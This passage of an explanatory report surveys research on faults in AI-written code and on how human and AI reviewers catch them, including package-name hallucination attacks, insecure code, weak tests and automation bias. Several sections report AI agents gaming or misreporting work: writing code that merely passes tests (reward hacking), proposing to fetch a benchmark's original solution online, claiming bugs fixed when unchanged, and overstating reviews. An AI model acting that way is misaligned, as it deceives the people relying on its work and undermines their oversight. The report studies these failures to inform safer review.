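Access to a compiler helps with some of these errors. A compiler translates a program into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks certain rules. *PROBE* (2026) found that returning the compiler's error messages to small Qwen2.5 models helped substantially more than including an example in the prompt. The improvement was largest in Rust, where the models' first attempts had especially many compilation errors and the compiler's messages are detailed. Models specialised for code had less to gain because they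 made fewer of these errors at the start. The comparison doesn't show that documentation is less useful than a compiler, because one example provides much less information than full documentation.

*Generative Compilation* (2026) checks the program while the model is still writing it and restarts when it detects an error. In one of the paper's tests, library interfaces have changed and the model has to use the compiler's messages to repair its code. This can work only if the change causes a compiler error, so it does not help when only a function's default behaviour has changed.

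### Invented packages

Most programs rely on packages that developers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent a package name. Normally the installation fails and somebody corrects the mistake. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has published malicious code under the invented one, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. This attack is called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

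Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Overall, 19.7% of recommended packages were invented, with an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that the invented packages had 205,474 different names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek, the open model, was no worse than the commercial models, which had barely improved since 2024.

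Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong. For example, a program may contain the line "import cv2" even though the package to install is called opencv-python. Churilov later checked every name against the live registries and removed such cases.

How often models invent names also depends on the request. The models Churilov tested did so more often when another language model had written the question (about 5% of mentions) than when it came from the programming forum Stack Overflow (2% to 3%). This may be because the forum's questions are closer to the training data. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. These models invented packages in response to 0% to 10% of routine requests, but 40% to 73% of requests designed to make them do so.

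The attack does happen, though the evidence suggests it is uncommon. Of 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the other registrations may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several products. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before choosing a package, and they may make fewer of these mistakes.

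### Code that fails a test

A failed test is a relatively harmless error, because the agent gets a specific message and can try again. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks in seven languages. Some tasks required one missing function and others a whole section of a project. The agents could build and run the project but not see the final tests. Five of the six passed the functional tests, which check whether the program meets its specification, on about 90% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed them on 73.6%.

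The agents often tested their own work. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote 27 checks, found that its program mishandled a damaged file, fixed the fault and ended with 33 checks. However, security experts who audited failed runs found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the wrong versions of library interfaces and often blamed "an environment issue" instead of running the project's build scripts. Qwen3.8-Max tended to write first and run the code later, and many of its programs froze or became extremely slow.

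### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose the housing association asks for a function that finds the earliest of several inspection dates:

```python
def next_inspection(dates):
    """Return the earliest date. Dates are text: DD/MM/YYYY."""
    return min(dates)
```

The test supplies 14/03/2027, 02/03/2027 and 27/03/2027, and the function correctly returns 02/03/2027. But the dates are text, and Python compares text one character at a time from the left. Given 05/06/2027 and 20/01/2027, the function returns the June date because 0 comes before 2, so the home that needs an inspection in January has to wait. The test did not reveal the fault because all its dates were in the same month, and adding more tests like it would not reveal the fault either.

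Real projects have similar gaps in their tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts, failed to fit a curve when some x or y values were missing. The project's test covered only data with missing values in both x and y, and a faulty patch from an IBM agent passed it.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests among the solutions of the 30 top agents on SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for parts of the code that the original tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches to find out what the tests still missed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Fable 5's 95% also comes from the original tests and may be too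 high, but Fable 5 is newer than the agents in the study, so its score can't be corrected by simply subtracting a fifth.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a pull request's tests check one particular change and may fail a different but equally valid solution. Another weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that its issues are public and may appear in training data. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

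An agent can also write code that passes the test without doing what the user requested. If someone told an agent only to make the inspection test pass, it could write a function that always returns 02/03/2027. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wu and colleagues found that an existing collection of security tests allowed this because many of the tests examined the program's text rather than its behaviour. A solution could sometimes pass just by including certain comments. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

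Direct measurements of how often agents do this are scarce. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) reports signs of reward hacking in under 1% of the trials in its first results, even though the agents had internet access. Later, on a task from the open-source project Immich, Claude Fable 5 identified that the task probably matched a real change to the project and proposed checking whether it could reach the original solution online. Snorkel tightened its restrictions in response. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

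### Insecure code

Ordinary tests check what a program does with expected input, so they can miss flaws that an attacker could exploit with unexpected input. Wu and colleagues built their 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities to test both functionality and security. The specifications described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden security tests then ran a known attack against each finished program.

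Claude Fable 5 did best, but only 25.1% of its programs both worked and withstood the attack, compared with 16.4% to 24.7% for the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked in 89.1% of tasks, but about 72% of those working programs were vulnerable, which a user who checked only that they worked would not have noticed.

The results differed widely between types of weakness:

| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Programs that worked and were secure, all six models |
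|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Make the program read or write outside the memory it should use | 34.3% |
| File handling | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Get their own text to run as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Load a data file that creates harmful objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | Use functions or records meant for someone else | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Submit values that the program should refuse | 14.6% |
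| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Read data that the program should withhold | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that models are better at securing code when the defence is already part of careful programming, such as checking a list's length before reading from it. The models almost never secured code when doing so depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal. The policy may not appear anywhere in the code, so someone has to put it in the specification.

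A single function call can make generated code insecure. Kimi-K3 was asked to write a program that imports archives of YAML data files, and it used the standard loading function. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the standard loader lets an uploaded file create objects of the uploader's choice. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the loader and passed every test.

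Telling a model to write secure code helps, but not enough. When every task included a sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked hardly changed. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Even with the added sentence, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable, and the models still did poorly at preventing information exposure and request forgery.

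Some of the vulnerabilities came from familiar code. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Most of the models did slightly better when they rebuilt a whole section than when they filled a gap in a vulnerable program, possibly because the surrounding code led them back to the original design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which studies the effect of surrounding code, also reports that a model's ability to find and repair vulnerabilities is unrelated to how secure its own code is.

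Every task is drawn from code in which human programmers had left a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so the 25% figure is not an estimate for ordinary software. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was tested and was also used to help write the specifications, though it ranked in the middle.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), an independent university study, found much smaller gaps on simpler tasks. In the study, 32 models wrote single functions for 119 tasks, 100 times each. The gap was the difference between the share of functions that worked and the share that both worked and resisted an attack. For the newest flagship models, it ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 64 points on the tasks that Wu and colleagues set, so the same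 model can look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the tasks. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark of complete server programs which the study cites, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed their functional tests.

In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more secure code than the oldest, but progress was uneven. OpenAI's gap fell from about 30 points with GPT-4o to 10 with GPT-5, then rose slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro reintroduced a type of injection flaw that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated, so an upgrade can bring security faults that the previous model avoided. Nearly all the models, old and new, wrote code that copied users' text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries.

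The design of a library can matter more than the choice of model. Many websites use signed tokens to confirm who a user is. When the models wrote code to check the signature, 73% of the working functions in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the permitted signing method before it will read a token, so nearly all the Python functions specified one. The other libraries made this optional.

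### Working code that maintainers would reject

Code can pass its tests and still not be worth using. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents and 47 by humans, without knowing who or what had written each one.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been merged into the projects. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

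Some of the rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other parts of the project, faults that the tests had missed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

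Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Newer benchmarks are designed to include code quality in the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one that combines hidden tests with criteria written by each project's maintainers, covering correctness, damage to existing features, style and local conventions. Failing any essential criterion reduces the score to zero. Cognition, which built the benchmark, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that even the most capable models struggled with it. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so an outside replication would be useful.

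A maintainer who reviews a single patch can only guess how easy it will be to build on. SlopCode Bench tests this more directly by making agents keep extending their own programs. A poor decision in an early stage can make every later stage harder, even if the program passed all its tests when the decision was made.

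## Checking generated code

Unlike a letter, code follows exact rules and can be run, so software can check much of it without information about the code's purpose. But each automatic check finds only certain kinds of fault, and some faults get past all of them.

### One change, six checks

Suppose an officer at the housing association asks a coding agent for a program that, every night, emails each tenant whose gas inspection is due within 30 days. The agent opens a pull request with several faults, and each of the usual checks can find a different one:

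| Check | What it can find in this change | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | The program passes a whole tenant record to a function that needs an email address | Wrong results from the right type of data, such as dates compared as text |
| Tests | A June inspection comes before a January one | Any situation that nobody wrote a test for |
| Static analysis, which searches code for risky patterns without running it | A tenant's name goes straight into a database command, so a tenant could enter a command as a name | Faults without a recognisable pattern, such as a missing rule about who may see what |
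| Dependency check, which looks up packages in registries and lists of known flaws | The email package is an old version with a known security hole | Flaws that nobody has reported, and misuse of a sound package |
| Human review | Tenants without an email address would get no notice | Faults that appear only when the program runs on real data |
| Trial release to a few users, with a way back to the old version | Tenants get the same email every night until the inspection | Faults that need a heavier load or a rare date |

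The program sends an email every night because the officer asked for one, so the repeated emails are not a programming mistake. The request was wrong, but this became clear only when the program emailed real tenants, and restoring the old version will not recall those emails.

All six checks miss two more faults. The mail service accepts only 100 messages an hour, and a trial with 20 homes never reaches that limit. The tenancy agreement requires 42 days' notice, but the officer wrote 30 in the specification. The program meets that specification, so only someone who compares it with the agreement will notice the error.

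A passing result is weak evidence that code works if the check did not run or examined the wrong thing. Drawing on incidents in one project, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) lists four concerns about automatic checks: whether a check observes the intended outcome or a convenient substitute, whether anything proves that it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether a wrong result could immediately cause harm. Agents often overstate what they have reviewed, so the log of the test run is better evidence than an agent's statement that all tests passed.

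### Why a model's own tests are weak evidence

A test consists of an input and an expected result. The `next_inspection` function from the previous section compares dates as text, so given 05/06/2027 and 20/01/2027 it wrongly returns the June date. A model writing a test for this function may well choose those two dates. But if it works out the expected result by following the code, it will record the June date as correct. The test will then pass on the faulty function and fail when somebody repairs it.

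Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this happens. Five models wrote Python programs for four sets of exercises, and the researchers compared the programs' behaviour with correct solutions. They discarded the faults that were easy to expose and kept the hardest one per task for each model, 6,066 in all. A model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. Depending on how the researchers selected the tests, the inputs made the program misbehave for 32% to 39% of the faults, but the tests failed, as they should have, for only 1% to 2%. For nearly all the other faults that the inputs exposed, the tests passed because their expected results concealed the fault.

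The researchers then hid the code and had a model work out the expected results from the task description alone. This raised the share of faults detected by about 6.6 percentage points on average for one group of tests, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and more than half of the faults they originally produced were easy to find, so the 1% to 2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary code. It does show that passing many tests means little if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests while looking at it.

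Tests also help an agent while it works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that agent-written tests can uncover unusual cases, but a test with the wrong expected result can misdirect the repair. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test for a reported bug as correct only if it reproduced the bug and passed once the known fix was in place. When models wrote tests without further guidance, 13% were correct on average. A method that first worked out the requirements raised this to between 23% and 46%.

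An independent test takes its expected result from somewhere other than the code being tested. A colleague who hasn't yet seen the code, or a different model without access to it, can write the test from the specification. Sometimes an older program that does the same job can supply the expected result. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which language models look for faults in large programs and then confirm each suspected fault by running a test. To check a C compiler, the system compiles a program with both that compiler and an established one, then compares the output.

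It also helps to run a new test on the old code, where it should fail. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes returned buggy code unchanged with a message that the bug was fixed. Tests that passed on the old code will still pass in such cases, so they can't show that the bug remains.

*Mutation testing* applies the same idea automatically. Software makes small deliberate changes to the program, such as replacing "earliest" with "latest", and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If no test fails after a change, the tests are not checking that part of the program. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, who said "I don't trust a test just because it passes", similarly recreated particular failures by hand to confirm that the tests caught them.

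Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are, but not whether their expected results are right. The original test of `next_inspection` used three dates in March. It fails if the function returns the latest date or the first one in the list, so it would do well in mutation testing, but it misses the real fault. Hamidi and colleagues likewise found that tests selected by mutation exposed about as many faults as tests selected to run every line.

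In *property-based testing*, a person writes a rule that must hold for every input, and software checks it on many random inputs. For `next_inspection`, the rule could be that no date in the list falls earlier in the calendar than the result. The function would break this rule on about 44% of random pairs of dates from the same year, so a test of ten pairs would miss the fault only about three times in 1,000. The rule must also be independent of the function's method. If a model writes a rule that also compares the dates as text, every pair will pass and the test will miss the fault.

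### When a computer checks a proof

A proof can cover every case, which random inputs can never do. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes out each step of an argument, and a small, well-tested program checks that every step follows from the ones before, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*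 (2026).

People still had to confirm that the proved statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions behind it had their usual meaning, and that nobody had added an extra assumption. This is a tiny fraction of the work of reading the proof, but the checker cannot do it, because it would also accept a proof of a slightly different statement.

Somebody could prove that `next_inspection` always returns the earliest date, but if they defined "earliest" as first in text order, the proof would be valid and the function would still return the wrong date. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, whereas few organisations have an exact statement of what their software should do. A proof also covers only the property that somebody chose to state, so a program that provably finds the right date can still email it to the wrong tenant.

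### How people review AI-written pull requests

Human review is the usual safeguard against a wrong specification, but many AI-written changes receive no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by other agents, 10.1% only by people and 31.1% by both. A person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all the pull requests.

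Whether a person reviews a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by people. In the remaining projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' pull requests. Some maintainers also read a change and merge it without commenting, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review.

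In projects where both agents and humans opened pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on the humans' pull requests. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation people did, especially since a bare "looks good to me" also counts as a review.

Reviews of AI-written code run a little longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects up to November 2025. It found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments are the agent's own replies. In one exchange, an agent offered to open a second pull request,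 but when the reviewer asked for it, the agent said it could not. The figure for AI-written code is based on only 6,519 of the conversations.

Reviewers themselves describe a bigger change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests. Almost two-thirds (64.9%) had less initial trust in the AI-written ones.

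| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Must be able to reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Relying less on tests makes sense when a model may have written them. However, these are descriptions of behaviour, and people may be less strict in practice when they are busy. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept short code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

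*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same respondents' answers about workload. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% have had more to review. Producing a change with an agent takes little effort, but somebody still has to work out why the change exists, whether it works and who will maintain it. If the submitter hasn't done this, the reviewer must, and the researchers call that leftover work "reviewability debt". Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that were small, well explained and backed by a person who understood them. A study the paper cites found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

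### What AI reviewers find and miss

Because people cannot keep up, many teams also use AI to review code, and AI review has improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified it in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

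Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The reviewers had caught half of the bugs, so together they and the model would have caught 82.1%. This assumes that people review just as carefully alongside an AI reviewer. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The benchmark also doesn't account for false alarms, and Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request.

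AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, so finding them took knowledge of the rest of the project. AI reviewers also tend to read code without running it, which made up only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a condition that didn't do what it was supposed to do according to both a comment and the pull request's description. People were better than the models at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

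*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects. The original review had missed all of these defects, so the closest comparison is with Opus 5's 64.2%. The models were also older (GPT-5.2 was the strongest) and worked mainly from the changed lines, while the agents in the other study could explore the whole project.

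In *CR-Bench-v2*, LLM judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Asking developers whether the comments help would not reveal the missed defects. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team can test it on a few dozen of its own old pull requests known to have introduced bugs.

Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of code review suggestions from AI and 56.5% of those from people, although developers may ignore a suggestion that is right. Over 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also often asked why a change was needed, which can reveal that the specification is wrong.

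Leaving the whole review to AI is associated with worse outcomes, but the cause is uncertain. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that had comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by bots and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Poor feedback from the bots may be partly responsible, but maintainers may also not comment on changes they don't want, which would leave those changes with only bot reviews.

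AI reviewers seem to do far worse on text that can't be run. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested them on instruction files, which contain directions for how coding agents should work in a project. Claude and OpenCode raised under 4% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. OpenCode praised the "correct folder structure" of a file that referred to a folder that did not exist.

### Failures in production

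Claims about the damage that AI-written code does are easier to find than well-documented cases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. That figure doesn't distinguish a company that had one brief outage from a company that has one every week. It also depends on knowing whether AI code caused each outage. An investigation can usually identify the faulty change, but as Rahman and colleagues note, even the reviewers of a change rarely know how each line was produced. A team that wants to know how often AI code causes its own outages should record which changes an agent wrote.

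The outages of November 2026 show how easily people can blame the wrong cause. On 13 November, US authorities grounded all departing flights for hours, and Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of the day. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a fix released in July. The fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it went unnoticed through more than three months of worldwide use. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

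AI did contribute indirectly to some of that month's outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI tools were uncovering security flaws, that IT teams were rushing to fix them, and that some of the fixes caused failures. A trial release lasting a week, or even a month, would not have exposed the Microsoft bug unless the right kind of load had occurred.

### What people still have to decide

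Somebody has to confirm that the specification is right, and the best person to do so is often not a programmer. An officer who handles tenants' complaints would probably spot both the nightly emails and the 30 days' notice in a one-page description of what the program will do. Asking for that description before the agent writes any code takes less work than finding the mistakes in a trial.

The people who maintain the software should judge whether the design fits the existing system. The association may already have a program that sends letters about inspections. If the agent builds a separate one for emails, both may work correctly until somebody changes the notice period in one and forgets the other. An AI reviewer that sees only the new code can't detect this duplication.

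The last thing to decide is what happens if the change turns out to be wrong. Yang and colleagues consider fully automated review defensible only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That would cover a new colour for the email's heading but not the reminder program, because a tenant who isn't told about a gas inspection may miss it, and an undetected boiler fault can be fatal. The association could keep its paper list of inspections for the first year, alert a named officer whenever the nightly run fails or sends nothing, and show that officer how to switch the program off.

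## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

Many safeguards for summaries, drafts and code depend on a person who reads and approves the output. The most direct way to measure how well that person catches errors is to plant some and count how many they find.

### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues did this for a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

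- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of them failed to deal properly with each error, and only five caught the missed ketoacidosis.

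With only 20 physicians, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance, so these results don't show that a misspelt medicine is easier to catch than a missed diagnosis, even though the misspelling is visible on the page. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelling and left it because the patient would understand, but that can't explain why so many left the advice about the blood clot.

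Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent the flawed draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to monitor review. Doctors at UC Davis changed about 85% of their AI-drafted notes, but that doesn't show that they checked those notes for errors.

All but one of the physicians sent at least one error to a patient, yet in a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

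The study was small, and a physician who knew the child might have thought of diabetes sooner. But physicians might also miss more errors in a real inbox, since those in primary care receive almost 50 messages a day. Because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves.

### Automation bias, falling attention and anchoring

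To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how people would have decided without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions made with and without AI by 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with a model's estimate of how likely each cause was. For the conditions that the model nearly always got wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without the model and 50% were correct with its estimates.

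Automation bias may be weaker when people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the result, who made judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, and four more found none. But the clinicians in the two medical experiments were also experts, and they still accepted many wrong outputs. Both experiments used simulated cases, so neither shows how the same clinicians behave with real patients.

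None of these studies compares summaries, drafts and code, so ranking them by automation bias takes some inference. The bias is probably worst for summaries, because people ask for a summary to avoid reading the source, which is where they would find evidence of an error.

Attention may also fall when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, but they did not test this explanation by varying the number of flawed drafts. If it is right, reviewers in a real deployment could do worse than the 20 physicians, who saw an error in more than one draft in five. An officer who reads 40 letters a day from a system that makes errors in 1% of them will see an error about every two and a half days. This probably matters most for routine letters, because they are numerous and look alike.

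A more accurate model leaves fewer errors even if its reviewers stop paying attention. Suppose 10% of letters contain an error and officers catch 60% of those, so 4% go out wrong. If a new model makes errors in only 1% of letters, at most 1% can go out wrong, however carelessly the officers read. But the organisation may keep relying on the officers to stop a rare and dangerous letter when they no longer do.

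Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggestion and move too little away from it. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe a related problem: once someone has supplied a diagnosis, less likely ones are harder to consider. A physician who has read "stomach bug" has to put that idea aside before thinking of diabetes. Anchoring affects the review of drafts most, because there are many acceptable ways to answer a letter and the draft determines which of them the reviewer thinks about. Anchoring may also explain why the UK adults left a model's invented reasons in their own opinion statements.

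### Effort, time and expertise

Reviewers can often accept an output with one click, but rejecting it usually creates work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects reviewers in an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each next to a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

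The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The group with the extra work was slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues call the tendency to reject less weak, but it still matters where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a wrong dose.

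They suggest having one group judge the output and another correct what the first rejects. At the housing association, an officer could reject a letter with one click and pass it to a colleague to rewrite.

Participants in the experiment handled the last seven figures the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't help, although it may have been too small or too hard to win. But among the participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of it overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. An organisation that lets its keenest AI users do the reviewing may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

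The largest differences were between types of error:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Broke the rules on which emissions count | 31% |

Participants had those rules on the screen but needed some understanding of emissions reporting to apply them. One suggested figure was correct, but only 21% accepted it. Recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, so more attention would not have helped the rest much. The participants were online workers, so experts would presumably do better, and reading ten tables was too short a task to show the effects of tiredness.

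Lack of expertise matters most when reviewing code. An office manager who can tell that a letter is rude can't see that a program compares dates as text. With summaries, the more common problem is that the reviewer doesn't have the source. A team leader who approves the minutes of a meeting they didn't attend can correct the grammar but can check little of the content.

Time pressure affects all three uses. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would writing the reply themselves. A busy physician must then either lose time or check less. Code reviewers probably face the most pressure, because an agent can make a change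 in minutes that takes an hour to understand. More than three-quarters of the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey already had more to review.

### How social workers check AI notes

For a 2026 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked at how people check AI output in their daily work. Its researchers held 39 interviews about tools that record a conversation and turn it into a care record. Most were with social workers, and the rest with managers and technical experts. The study covered 17 local authorities.

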